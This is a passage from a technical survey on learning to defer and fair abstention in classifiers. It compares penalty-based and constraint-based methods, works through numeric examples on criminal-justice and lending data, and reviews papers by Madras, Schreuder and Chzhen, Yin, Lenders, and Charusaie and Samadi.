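When c is below 0.6, the total falls as a rises, so the system defers half of group A. It stops there because deferring more would open a gap in the other direction. When c is above 0.6, the total rises with a, so the system defers nobody. The deferral rate is 25% for every positive c below 0.6 and zero for every c above it. At exactly 0.6, every rate from 0 to 25% gives the same total of 0.35, so no value of c makes 10% the unique best rate.

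The jump is abrupt because every case in group A is equally worth deferring. Real scores vary, which makes more rates reachable. Suppose the model's chance of wrongly flagging someone in group A ranges evenly from 10% to 50%, still averaging 30%, and the judge's is always 10%. The system then defers the riskiest cases first, and a charge of 0.96 gives a rate of exactly 10%, with a gap of 2.8 points. But a charge of 0.85 or less gives 14.6%, the rate at which the gap closes, and a charge of 1.2 or more gives zero. The rates in between all require a charge within the narrow range from 0.85 to 1.2, and finding the right one in advance would require knowing how much better the judge is on each kind of case.

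### Why a penalty weight is not the same as a limit

The charge and the limit are nevertheless closely related. If the designer in the first version of the example minimises error plus gap subject to a deferral rate of at most 10%, raising the limit to 11% would allow the system to defer another 2% of group A. That would lower the average error by 0.2 points and the gap by 0.4, a total of 0.6 points for one extra point of deferral. This ratio of 0.6 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier and also the charge at which the deferral rate jumps from 25% to zero.

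Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a general version of this for convex problems, where the objective is shaped like a bowl, possibly with flat stretches. If the penalty weight equals the multiplier, the solution to the constrained problem also minimises the penalised objective, but it may not be the only solution that does. In the example, it ties with every other rate between 0 and 25%.

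Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, found the same kind of tie in ordinary abstention, with no expert and no fairness condition. The best rule decides the cases below some level of risk and abstains on those above it, whether the designer sets a cost per abstention or a minimum coverage. The two approaches differ only for cases exactly at that level. The classifier can treat these cases either way under a cost, but to meet a coverage target it has to decide a particular share of them, which it can do by drawing lots. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) also finds that the best classifier under a cap on abstentions is randomised when the scores can have any distribution.

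In the example, all of group A is at the critical level, so meeting the 10% limit means giving each member a one-in-five chance of seeing the judge. A court might find that hard to justify to two defendants with identical files when only one of them sees the judge. Schreuder and Chzhen add tiny random numbers to tied scores, which has the same effect.

When a problem isn't convex, there may be no penalty weight that gives the constrained solution. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x subject to a limit on sin x, for x between 0 and π/2. If the limit is 0.5, the solution is x = π/6. Minimising cos x + c sin x instead gives x = π/2 for any weight c below 1, and sin x is then twice the limit. Any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so varying the weight in the joint version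 of the 2018 method could also skip over a target rate.

Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many attempts. Ramirez and colleagues describe a search for a good weight that took seven full training runs, on a network that had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero. In another test, a classifier's average predicted probability for one category had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average close to 70%. The nearest one that met the requirement overshot it, with an accuracy of 74%. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a better weight.

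Their alternative adjusts the weight during training, raising it while the model violates the limit and lowering it when the model is within the limit. On the same test, this method reached the target with 84% accuracy, and each run took about 5% longer. A deferral system could use the same method by raising the charge whenever it deferred more than 10% of the training cases. The method could still have trouble with an abrupt jump like the one in the two-group example, where the charge might keep swinging above and below 0.6. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the adjustments to solve the cosine problem.

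The two methods also differ in who chooses the number. A court administrator knows how many files the judges can read and can set a limit of 10% without understanding the model. A penalty of 0.96 means nothing to the administrator, so an engineer will probably choose it. Ramirez and colleagues argue that this weakens accountability. Anyone can check whether a system meets a stated limit, and raising the limit is a visible decision, but lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning. They accept that a penalty may be the better choice when there is no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable. Fairness gaps may lack such a line, since few people could say why 3 points is tolerable and 4 is not, but workloads more often have one.

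A limit that holds on the training data can still fail on new cases, as Ramirez and colleagues concede. Replacing the limit with a penalty doesn't solve that problem. Schreuder and Chzhen's bounds do cover new cases, as long as the population stays the same.

### What a fixed rate leaves open

A limit on the deferral rate controls the judge's workload and little else. In the two-group example, the court could use its 10% in several ways:

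- a fifth of group A, for a gap of 6 points
- a tenth of each group, for a gap of 8 points
- a fifth of group B, for a gap of 10 points

Schreuder and Chzhen's method avoids some of this uncertainty because the designer sets a deferral rate for each group. But the designer has to know which rates to set, and the method uses no information about the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly flagged 50% of group A instead of 10%. Deferring a fifth of group A would then raise its false positive rate to 34% and widen the gap to 14 points. Schreuder and Chzhen's method would still defer the same people, and its coverage and demographic-parity conditions would hold as well as before. The 2018 method would learn from the judge's record and stop deferring group A.

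The 2021 method's focus on demographic parity is easier to change, because the later framework by Chzhen and colleagues can also use equalised odds as a constraint.

Fixing the overall deferral rate can also leave the workload uneven within a team of experts. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud-detection data set for testing learning to defer, includes a separate capacity for each expert, but its creators found no existing baseline methods that could take these capacities into account. A 10% deferral rate could therefore be within the team's total capacity while one analyst has twice as many cases as she can handle.

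### The methods side by side

Three later methods combine parts of the two approaches. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) can constrain both the fairness of the whole system and the expert's workload. Yin and colleagues limit how often the model abstains and how unfair it is on the cases it decides. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) adds a workload limit to a loss that gives more weight to groups whose losses differ most from the overall pattern.

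| | Madras and colleagues | Schreuder and Chzhen | Charusaie and Samadi | Yin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness notion | Equalised odds | Demographic parity | Demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds | Demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds | Similar losses across groups |
| Decisions covered | Whole system | Model's only | Whole system | Model's only | Whole system |
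| Expert modelled | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rate control | Charge per deferral | Exact rate for each group | Upper limit | Upper limit for each group | Upper limit during training |
| Data needed | Outcomes, groups and expert decisions | A trained classifier, plus unlabelled cases with groups | Outcomes, groups and expert decisions | A trained classifier, plus outcomes and groups | Outcomes, groups and expert decisions |
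| Guarantee on new cases | None | Rate and parity, within a margin that shrinks with more data | Proved for one constraint at a time | None, tested by experiment | None for the rate |

All the methods that cover the whole system need a record of the expert's decisions. Methods that don't use one can offer guarantees only about the model's own decisions. This includes Schreuder and Chzhen's method, the only one here that guarantees a rate and a fairness condition together.

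### Tuning a threshold to hit a target rate

Designers often set the deferral rate only after training, by moving the threshold on the gate's output until the gate defers the target share of held-out cases. *Density-Ratio Losses* calls this approach common. Moving the threshold requires no retraining or true outcomes, and the designer can do it in minutes. In that paper's tests, the accuracy of its own method held up well across different deferral rates, though its proofs cover only a fixed charge. The tests did not measure fairness between groups.

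Moving the threshold can undo the fairness the system reached in training. Suppose training in the two-group example produced a gate that defers half of group A and nobody else, so the gap is zero at a deferral rate of 25%. If the court then asks for a rate of 10%, the designer raises the threshold, the gate defers only a fifth of group A, and the gap rises to 6 points.

Giving the court more judges can have the same effect. If the designer lowers the threshold to defer 40% of cases, and the gate ranks everyone in group A above everyone in group B, it will defer 80% of group A. Group A's false positive rate then falls to 14% while group B's stays at 20%. The gap is again 6 points, now to group B's disadvantage.

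With the current model, the smallest possible gap at a 10% deferral rate is 6 points, though retraining might reduce it. For example, raising the score needed to flag someone in group A would lower that group's false positive rate but miss more of its reoffenders. Charusaie and Samadi show that, under demographic parity, the best deferral rule depends on the thresholds the classifier uses for each group, so a designer can't choose the two separately. A classifier that suits a deferral rate of 25% may not suit one of 10%.

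Designers can also include fairness when they tune the threshold. To compare methods, Rosenblatt and Witter chose the abstention rate that minimised a combined score of error, demographic-parity gap and equalised-odds gap. But then the tuning again determines the rate, instead of the court. A single threshold usually can't meet both a workload target and a fairness target. Using a separate threshold for each group gives the designer a second number to adjust, but in the example no pair of thresholds closes the gap while deferring fewer than 25% of cases.

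A designer who moves the threshold should at least measure the gap again on the whole system's decisions. Unlabelled cases are enough to tune the threshold to the expert's intended workload, but measuring the gap also requires the true outcome of every held-out case and the expert's decision on the deferred ones. A team that tunes on unlabelled cases alone may therefore not notice that the gap has reopened.

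## Abstaining under equalised odds without lowering any group's accuracy

A designer can also set the fairness limit and the workload limit together, before deciding which cases to defer. Schreuder and Chzhen do this for demographic parity. Yin and colleagues do it for equalised odds as well, and require that no group's accuracy falls. They start from a trained classifier and allow each of its predictions to be withdrawn (an abstention) or reversed.

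### The integer program

An integer program is an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Here the designer needs past cases with known outcomes, and each case n has two unknowns that can be 0 or 1:

- ωₙ is 1 if the model decides the case and 0 if it abstains
- fₙ is 1 if the original prediction is reversed and 0 if it stands

The program minimises the number of wrong predictions among the cases with ωₙ = 1, within three limits:

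- Abstention: in each group z, the model decides at least a share 1 − δ_z of the cases.
- Fairness: between any two groups, the true positive rates differ by at most ε, and so do the true negative rates.
- No harm: in each group, the error rate on decided cases is at most (1 + η_z) × e_z, where e_z is the original classifier's error rate in that group.

No group may lose any accuracy when η_z = 0, while η_z = 0.1 means an error rate of 10% could rise to 11%. The designer can replace the equalised-odds limit with one for demographic parity or for equal true positive rates alone. The equalised-odds version took 34 seconds to solve on about 38,000 census records.

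The fairness limit uses rates that count only the model's decisions in the numerator but include everyone in the group with the relevant outcome in the denominator, even people on whom the model abstained. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants who would repay. The model approves 70 in each group. It refuses the other 30 in group A, while in group B it refuses 10 and abstains on 20. The true positive rate used in the fairness limit is 70% for both groups, but among decided cases alone it is 70% for group A and 87.5% for group B.

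The method includes reversals because abstention alone often can't close a gap. Yin and colleagues give the example of two groups with approval rates of 30% and 70%, a tolerance of 10 points and an abstention limit of 10%. Abstaining on approved people in the second group lowers its rate only to 60%. Reversing the approvals of another 20% of the group brings the rate to 40%, which is within the tolerance.

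### How much abstention a fairness limit requires

For equalised odds, Yin and colleagues prove that the program always has a solution, even when it is not allowed to abstain. This is a modest result, because the program is given the true outcomes. It can therefore reverse every wrong prediction, which leaves no errors in any group and so no gap between groups.

They call this solution trivial and propose an extra rule to exclude it: the program must make at least as many errors in each group as the best classifier would without abstaining. Even with this rule, the program may satisfy equalised odds without abstaining. If the best classifier errs on 10% of each group, the program can rearrange the errors so that it misclassifies 10% of the positive cases and 10% of the negative cases in both groups. They seem to have run the experiments without the rule. In one test on the census data, the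 original classifier classified 98.8% of one group and 90.3% of the other correctly, and the program raised these figures by about 1.2 and 9.8 points, to almost 100%.

Demographic parity is different, because even a perfect classifier violates it when one group has more qualified people. Let H be the group with the higher share of qualified people, τ_H, and L the group with the lower share, τ_L. With η = 0, the program has a solution only if the abstention limit for group H satisfies

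δ_H ≥ 1 − (1 + ε + e_L − τ_H + τ_L) / (1 − e_H).

If the right-hand side is zero or negative, no abstention is needed. Group L never needs any.

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 are qualified in H and 300 in L. The original classifier errs on 10% of each group, and the tolerance is 5 points. The formula gives 1 − 0.85/0.9, or 5.6%, and a head count shows why:

1. In group L, the program may make 100 errors. It spends them all on approving unqualified people, which brings approvals to 400.
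2. Group H may therefore have at most 450 approvals.
3. The program abstains on 56 qualified people in H. It decides the other 944 and may be wrong about 94 of them, so it refuses 94 qualified people. That leaves 600 − 56 − 94 = 450 approvals.

The table applies the formula to other tolerances, and to a classifier that makes half as many errors.

| Largest gap allowed | Minimum abstention in H, 10% errors | Minimum abstention in H, 5% errors |
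|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0% | 10.5% |
| 5 points | 5.6% | 15.8% |
| 2 points | 8.9% | 18.9% |
| 0 points | 11.1% | 21.1% |

A more accurate classifier requires more abstention, because the no-harm rule then allows the program fewer errors to use in evening out approvals. The rule keeps each group's accuracy from falling but doesn't protect individuals. At the minimum abstention rate of 5.6%, the program has to refuse 94 qualified people.

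All the abstentions in this example fall on qualified people in one group. Yin and colleagues anticipate objections to this and offer a version that limits how far abstention rates may differ between groups among people with the same outcome. This version can't make fewer errors than the original program, and may make more.

### Learning to imitate the program

The program can't handle a new applicant because nobody knows their true outcome yet. Yin and colleagues therefore train two neural networks on its solutions, one to reproduce the abstentions and the other to reproduce the reversals. Charusaie and Samadi criticise this kind of training on deferral labels.

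The program uses only each person's group, true outcome and original prediction, so swapping two people who match on all three doesn't change the result. Its choice between them is arbitrary, and a network can't learn that choice. Before training the network, Yin and colleagues therefore reassign the abstentions within each set of matching people to the cases with the lowest confidence scores, and the reversals to the next lowest.

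The abstention network then agreed with the program on 90% to 96% of the training cases when the abstention limit was 10%. But a network that never abstained would agree on at least 90%, so at the lowest of these figures the network may have learned very little. The reversal network did worst on the COMPAS data, where agreement fell to 76% in one setting. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the type of network, which had also classified only 72% of those defendants correctly when making the original predictions. A more basic difficulty is that the network has to detect when the original prediction is wrong, and a good classifier would already have used any features that revealed this.

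The limits on fairness, abstention and accuracy therefore hold for the program's solution on past cases, and nothing guarantees them for new ones.

### Results on new cases

Yin and colleagues tested the method on the Adult census data, COMPAS, and records of law students, where the task is to predict who drops out within two years. They varied the abstention limit up to about 30%, with η set to zero. The table gives results on test data, including one set from the review version of their paper. The changes are approximate because they come from colour scales, and each range covers every combination of limits.

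| Data and fairness notion | Original gap | Reduction in gap | Change in group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, equalised odds | 23 points | 4 to 16 points | 0 to +2 points |
| Adult, equal true positive rates | 20 points | 4 to 18 points | 0 to +2 points |
| COMPAS, demographic parity | 19 points | 0 to 13 points | −7 to +1 points |
| COMPAS, equal true positive rates | 22 points | 0 to 15 points | −5 to 0 points |
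| Law students, equal true positive rates | 9 points | −2 to +5 points | 0 to +4 points |

The method usually narrowed the gap, but not to within the designer's tolerance. On Adult with equalised odds, the tolerances were 5 points or less, while the remaining gaps were roughly 7 to 19 points. The no-harm rule held on Adult but failed on COMPAS, where one group lost as much as 7 points of accuracy. With about 1,100 test defendants in each group, a loss of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

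The method still did better than the two it was compared with, which generally reduced the gap less and lowered the worst-affected group's accuracy more. One was a 2021 method by Lee and colleagues that equalises precision, the share of positive predictions that are right. The other was Madras and colleagues' rejection-learning baseline, which has a fixed penalty for abstaining and no expert, so the comparison did not test learning to defer.

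### Abstaining on predictions that look unfair

A loan officer who receives a case from this system doesn't learn why the model abstained. Lenders et al. designed their classifier, which also abstains on predictions that look unfair, to give a reason.

In one example, the model gives a woman in her sixties who works in sales a 74% chance of having a low income. It predicts a low income for 90% of women of that age in sales but only 40% of the men, a disparity the classifier has recorded as suspicious. Two-thirds of the white men most similar to her in the data have a high income, but none of the similar people from other groups do. The classifier therefore flags the prediction as unfair. Because the model is fairly confident, the case goes to a reviewer along with these comparisons. If the model had been less confident, the classifier would have reversed the prediction itself.

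The designer chooses the coverage and the share of abstentions reserved for unfair predictions. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, coverage is 80%, and unfair predictions have priority for all 200 abstentions. If 120 predictions look unfair, the reviewer gets all of them and the 80 least certain of the rest. If 260 look unfair, the reviewer gets the 200 of these with the highest confidence, and the classifier reverses the other 60.

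Lenders and colleagues tested the method on US income data at 80% coverage, with groups defined by race and sex. The table shows the false negative rates for one type of classifier (XGBoost), meaning the share of high earners labelled low earners among the decided cases.

| | Model decides everyone | Abstains when uncertain | Abstains when uncertain or unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 29% | 20% | 33% |
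| White women | 57% | 62% | 47% |
| Black men | 57% | 65% | 61% |
| Black women | 62% | 80% | 62% |
| Largest difference between any two groups | 33 points | 65 points | 29 points |
| Overall accuracy | 81% | 87% | 84% |

Abstaining based on uncertainty alone nearly doubled the largest difference between groups. Adding the fairness check prevented this increase but lowered accuracy by 3 points. With the check, the largest difference was only 4 points smaller than with the original classifier, and that reduction came from more misses among white men. The rates for Black men and women also have standard errors of around 10 points.

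On Wisconsin court data, where the task was to predict who would not reoffend, the check did not change the gaps between groups with XGBoost. With a random forest, it reduced the largest difference in false negative rates from 13 points to 10. Lenders and colleagues think their test for unfairness was too strict on this data. When they counted every prediction that matched a suspicious pattern as unfair, the random forest's error rates became nearly equal across groups.

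### Whether the reasons help reviewers

The explanation is meant to help a reviewer tell discrimination from a justified difference. Lenders and colleagues describe two Black women in their thirties who work in management. The classifier predicted a low income for both and flagged both predictions. Many of the white men compared with the first woman have more education and work longer hours, so a reviewer might keep her prediction. The men compared with the second woman match her in education and hours, so a reviewer might overrule her prediction.

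*A GUI for the Fair & Explainable Selective Classifier IFAC* (Lenders, Pellungrini and Giannotti) describes a prototype screen that lists these similar people and highlights how they differ from the person under review. It uses five people from the favoured group and five from outside it, so changing one person's income moves the unfairness score by 20 points. A prediction is flagged if its score is above 20 points. Reviewers can view cases but can't yet change a decision, and nobody has tested whether the screen improves their decisions.

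The nearest evidence comes from *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), in which 48 Americans without legal training made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed bias. Accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions. The average difference between Black and white candidates in wrongful denials of parole fell from 40 points when participants decided alone to 20 with advice and 17 with the chart.

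Much of that fall may be due to the unequal numbers of decisions. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, so the rates for each race were calculated from two, four and eight candidates who would not reoffend. Someone who wrongly refused 40% of such candidates regardless of race would show average differences between races of about 36, 27 and 19 points by chance. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but these chance differences are close to the observed differences. The charts showed random numbers, so the study could not test whether accurate explanations help.

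### The expert's own errors

Neither method accounts for how well the expert decides the cases it abstains on. An abstention adds no error in Yin and colleagues' program, and Lenders and colleagues measure error rates only on the cases their system decides.

In the lending example, the program meets its 5-point tolerance by abstaining on 56 qualified applicants in group H. If the loan officer correctly approves all 56, group H's approval rate rises to 50.6% while group L's stays at 40%. That 10.6-point gap is wider than the 10 points the program could have reached without abstaining. Under equalised odds, the measured approval rate among applicants who would repay was 70% in both groups, but group B's rises to 90% if the officer approves its 20 applicants left undecided.

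An unfair expert can more directly undo the fairness gained by abstaining. In a large study, Gaudeul found that human overseers overrode a fair AI's suggestions to suit their own discriminatory preferences. A reviewer who receives a case because the model's prediction looked unfair could make the same unfair decision.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* describes 100 people with identical records, exactly half of whom have the outcome in question. Its classifier abstains on such groups because the data rule out both predictions. The paper criticises earlier methods for not separating these cases from ones where the model is merely uncertain. An expert with the same records would also have to guess, so deferring these cases helps only if the expert can get more information about the people.

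Yin and colleagues sketch a version of their program for designers who have an expert's decision on every training case. It adds the expert's errors on abstained cases to the objective and to the no-harm rule, and counts the expert's decisions when measuring the gap between groups. They report no experiments with it.

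## Constraining the fairness and the workload of the whole human-machine system

Yin and colleagues only sketched a version of their program that takes the expert's decisions into account. In 2024, Charusaie and Samadi developed a method based on those decisions. It looks for the most accurate combination of model and deferral rule that keeps both the unfairness of the system prediction and the expert's share of cases within set limits.

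### A fair model and a fair expert can form an unfair system

Auditing the model and the expert separately can't establish that the system is fair. Charusaie and Samadi show this with an abstract example, which the table below adapts to loans. There are four equally common kinds of applicant, all of whom would repay.

| Applicant | Group | Model | Loan officer | Most accurate system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
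| 1 | A | approves | refuses | approves (model decides) |
| 2 | A | refuses | approves | approves (officer decides) |
| 3 | B | approves | approves | approves |
| 4 | B | refuses | refuses | refuses |

The model and the officer each approve half of each group, so each has equal true positive rates across the groups. The most accurate system lets the model decide on applicant 1 and defers applicant 2 to the officer. It approves everyone in group A but only half of group B, a gap of 50 percentage points. The gap arises because the model and the officer wrongly refuse different people in group A, so each can make up for the other's errors, but they refuse the same person in group B.

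The system treats nobody in group B worse than the model alone did. But group B's rate is 50% whatever the gate does, so equal rates would require group A's rate to fall back to 50%. With these two decision-makers, no system can be both perfectly fair and more than 50% accurate. If the bank tolerated a gap of 20 points, it could send applicant 2 to the officer 40% of the time, which would give group A a rate of 70%.

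The bank faces this choice only because the model is fixed. A retrained model that approved all four applicants would make no mistakes. Charusaie and Samadi therefore choose the model's decisions and the deferral rule together. This also guarantees that some system meets the limits, since a system that gives everyone the same answer and never defers has equal error rates and no workload. With a fixed model, there may be no system that meets them.

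The same thing happens when classifiers are combined in other ways. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) showed that components that are fair on their own can form an unfair system, and that seemingly unfair components can be carefully combined into a fair one. Suppose that two banks each approve half of each group, and an applicant needs a loan from only one of them. If the banks approve the same people in group B but opposite halves of group A, everyone in group A can get a loan, but only half of group B can. Dwork and Ilvento mainly study individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people, but they extend their results to many definitions of group fairness.

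### The limits

*Who Should Predict?* had already written down a limit on the share of deferred cases and a requirement that the combined system be equally accurate for every group. Equal accuracy is a weaker requirement than equalised odds, which Charusaie and Samadi's framework can impose. The problem is to minimise the system's error rate subject to:

- a deferral rate of at most b
- a difference of at most δ between the groups' true positive rates
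- a difference of at most δ between their false positive rates

Both differences have to be within δ, whereas the equalised-odds gap in the 2018 method averages them.

The framework also allows other limits, such as a maximum error rate for one category, but each limit can depend only on the system's final decision and on whether the expert made it. A court could not use the framework to limit the model's false positive rate over all defendants, because that rate includes what the model would have predicted for defendants whose cases the judge decided.

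### Why the best fixed rule is hard to find

A workload limit alone makes the problem difficult if the rule must treat identical cases identically. Suppose an expert who never errs can take 10% of all cases, and the model errs on only three types of case.

| Type | Share of all cases | Model's error rate | Errors avoided by deferring the whole type |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6% | 50% | 3 points |
| Y | 5% | 40% | 2 points |
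| Z | 5% | 40% | 2 points |

Type X has the highest error rate, but deferring it leaves too little room to defer all of Y or all of Z, so the system avoids 3 points of error. Deferring Y and Z instead avoids 4 points. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. Charusaie and Samadi prove that every knapsack problem can be rewritten as a deferral problem of this kind. Finding the best deterministic rule is therefore NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. With 40 types, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations to check.

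*Who Should Predict?* also contains a hardness result, but Charusaie and Samadi point out that it comes from restricting the model and the gate to simple forms, such as straight-line boundaries. Their own hardness result comes from the distribution of the cases and holds for any kind of model.

The difficulty disappears if the system can randomise its decisions. It can then defer all of X and a random 80% of Y, which uses the whole 10% and avoids 4.6 points of error. In general, the designer chooses the probabilities that the system predicts negative, predicts positive or defers for each kind of case. The error rate, the workload and the differences between groups are all weighted sums of these probabilities, so the problem becomes a linear programme.

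The hardness result matters less in practice than it may seem. Drawing lots is only needed for the type at the edge of the workload limit, so a rule that doesn't draw lots loses at most what deferring part of that type would have saved. When nearly every case is different, that type may be a single case. Charusaie and Samadi prove that, on n distinct training cases, a simple ranking by how much each deferral would save comes within 1/n of the best randomised rule.

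### A price for each limit

Charusaie and Samadi solve the randomised problem by extending a result that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Neyman and Pearson looked for the test that rejects a false hypothesis as often as possible while limiting how often it rejects a true one. They proved that the best test divides the probability of the data under the alternative hypothesis by their probability under the hypothesis being tested, and rejects the latter when this ratio passes a threshold. The test therefore rejects in the cases that give the most correct rejections for each false one.

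A deferral system has more than two options and can have several limits. For each case x, the extended rule calculates

score of an option = P(the option gives the right answer) − k₁ψ₁ − k₂ψ₂ − …

and chooses the option with the highest score. Here ψᵢ is the amount that the option adds to the quantity under limit i, and kᵢ is the price of that limit, which is the same for every case. For a workload limit, ψ is 1 for deferring and 0 for either prediction.

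The theorem applies when the limits are not at the edge of what is achievable. In that case, some set of penalty weights, with a suitable way of breaking ties, gives the most accurate system that meets the limits exactly. If no weight is negative, no system that stays within the limits is more accurate. Every other optimal system that meets the limits exactly follows the same rule on almost every case.

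The multipliers on the constraints are closely related to penalty weights, and ties between deferring a case and keeping it cause the same problem. Charusaie and Samadi criticise earlier methods for finding the right multiplier but neglecting ties. In their example, the expert is always right and the model is right half the time on every kind of case. When the multiplier is at its critical value of 0.5, deferring and keeping score the same on every case. A system that resolves ties in the model's favour then never defers and has an error rate of 50%. Deferring the 10% of cases that the workload limit allows would reduce it to 45%.

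### One applicant under demographic parity

Suppose a loan applicant has a 60% chance of repaying. The loan officer has a 70% chance of being right about similar applicants and approves 60% of them. The two groups are equally large, and the system currently approves too many people in group A.

For demographic parity, the penalty on an approval is k divided by the group's share of the population, with opposite signs for the two groups. If k is 0.05 and each group is half the population, an approval carries a penalty of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 in group A and a bonus of 0.1 in group B. A deferral leads to an approval 60% of the time, so its penalty or bonus is 0.06.

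| | No fairness limit | Applicant in group A | Applicant in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for refusing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Score for approving | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Score for deferring | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Officer's advantage over the model's best option | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Decision if each deferral also costs 0.12 | model approves | officer decides | model approves |

In group A, the fairness limit raises the officer's advantage from 0.10 to 0.14. This is now above the workload penalty of 0.12, so the case goes to the officer instead of the model. The advantage rises because group A has too many approvals and the officer might refuse the applicant, even though the model's and the officer's chances of being right haven't changed.

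Schreuder and Chzhen's method has no equivalent of the 0.06, because an abstention adds nothing to its count of positive predictions. Charusaie and Samadi's rule needs an estimate of what the officer will decide, so it can favour deferring one applicant but not another with the same score.

### The scores for equalised odds

Equalised odds needs two prices, one for the difference in true positive rates and one for the difference in true negative rates. (Equal true negative rates are the same thing as equal false positive rates.) With M for the expert's decision and c for the workload price, the scores for a case are:

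- predict negative: w₀ × P(Y = 0)
- predict positive: w₁ × P(Y = 1)
- defer: w₁ × P(M = 1 and Y = 1) + w₀ × P(M = 0 and Y = 0) − c

The weights w₁ and w₀ are the values of a correct positive and a correct negative decision. Both are 1 when there is no fairness limit. With one, w₁ is

1 − k₁ / P(Y = 1 and A = 1) in group 1, and 1 + k₁ / P(Y = 1 and A = 0) in group 0.

The formula for w₀ has k₂ in place of k₁ and Y = 0 in place of Y = 1. The rule therefore gives correct positive decisions more weight in the group where they are too rare. (The derivation in the paper's appendix has M = 1 where the last probability should have M = 0, but the table in its main text is correct.)

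For the same applicant, the officer correctly approves with probability 0.45 and correctly refuses with probability 0.25. Suppose w₀ is 1 in both groups, while w₁ is 0.8 in group A and 1.2 in group B. In group A, the score is 0.48 for approving and 0.61 for deferring, before the workload penalty. The difference of 0.13 is slightly more than the penalty of 0.12, so the model defers to the officer. In group B, the scores are 0.72 and 0.79. The difference of 0.07 is less than the penalty, so the model approves the applicant itself.

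The designer now needs to know both how often the expert is right and how those right answers divide between positive and negative decisions, for each kind of case. Two officers who are both right about 70% of similar applicants can have different scores if one often approves applicants and the other rarely does.

The formulas above require each person's group as an input. Charusaie and Samadi also derive versions that replace the group with its probability given the other features. A lender that can't ask applicants about their race could use these, although it would still need past records that include race.

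### Finding the prices

The algorithm is a form of post-processing:

1. Divide past cases, with their outcomes, groups and expert decisions, into a training set and a validation set.
2. Use the training set to fit models that estimate the probabilities in the scores.
3. Use the validation set to find prices that meet the limits.
4. For each new case, choose the option with the highest score.

If the court later changes its workload limit, the designer needs to repeat only step 3. That step also recalculates the fairness penalties, so it avoids reopening the gap, which can happen when the designer moves only the deferral threshold.

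Step 3 is easy with one limit. Raising the penalty never increases the restricted quantity, so a computer can quickly find the lowest penalty that meets the limit. With several limits, Charusaie and Samadi use an exhaustive search. Equalised odds with a workload limit can need three penalties, and trying 100 values for each means a million combinations. Every further limit multiplies that number by 100. The search may be avoidable, because the randomised problem on the validation set is a linear programme, and standard software for solving these also calculates the penalties.

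### What the guarantees cover

The July 2024 preprint proved guarantees for a single limit and left multiple limits to future research. The final version, published at NeurIPS that December, states that a system that meets several limits on the validation set will also nearly meet them on new cases, but the proof in its appendix still covers only rules with one penalty weight. The same kind of argument should work for several weights, with a somewhat larger margin. The guarantee of near-optimal accuracy still covers only one limit, and it requires that small changes in the weight noticeably change the limited quantity.

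The margin shrinks as the validation set grows, but the proved version is very loose. One of its terms is

12d × √( ln(12d/ε) / n ),

where d is the number of options, n is the number of validation cases and ε is the accepted chance of failure. With three options, 5,000 cases and 95% confidence, this is 36 × √(6.58 / 5,000) = 1.31, or 131 percentage points. A difference between two rates can't exceed 100 points, so the guarantee is empty at that size. Reducing this term alone to 5 points would take about 3.4 million cases.

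Errors in the estimated probabilities add to the margin for every constraint except a workload limit. These errors did not affect demographic parity in the 2021 method, but they do here because demographic parity now depends on estimates of how often the expert says yes. A designer can check the estimates by counting the system's actual errors in each group, since the validation set includes the true outcomes and the expert's decisions.

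### Tests with human and simulated experts

Charusaie and Samadi first tested the method on COMPAS data for 7,214 defendants. For 1,000 of them, the data include predictions by people who read a description of the case and judged whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. These human predictions improve on the simulated judge used in the 2018 experiments.

The experiment measured fairness as demographic parity between white and non-white defendants. It compared Charusaie and Samadi's method with the 2018 method, using a demographic-parity penalty at 100 different weights, and with Mozannar and Sontag's method, whose thresholds were moved after training. All three used small neural networks, and the results are averages over ten runs. Charusaie and Samadi's method reached smaller demographic-parity gaps than the other two, but it was not necessarily more accurate when the size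 of the gap didn't matter.

The comparison supports setting limits instead of searching through penalty weights, but only for demographic parity. It doesn't show how the 2018 method compares on equalised odds, the goal Madras and colleagues designed it for. The results are also imprecise. Measuring the outcome of a deferral requires a human decision, so at most 1,000 defendants were usable. Even if all 1,000 were in the test set and half were white, a difference between two positive rates near 50% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

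A test on ACSIncome, an income-prediction dataset with 1.6 million rows from the American Community Survey, used equalised odds as the fairness goal. The simulated expert was 85% accurate for white people and 60% accurate for everyone else. On the test data, the system stayed within fairness tolerances ranging from about 2.5 to 20 points. Its accuracy stayed close to 87%, varying by less than a point, and was slightly higher at looser tolerances.

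This is the best evidence that the method controls equalised odds for a whole system with a biased expert. It also shows how pessimistic the proved margin is, because the term calculated above would be 7 points even if all 1.6 million rows were in the validation set. But few courts or hospitals have that much data, and a simulated expert with a fixed accuracy for each group is much easier to model than a person.

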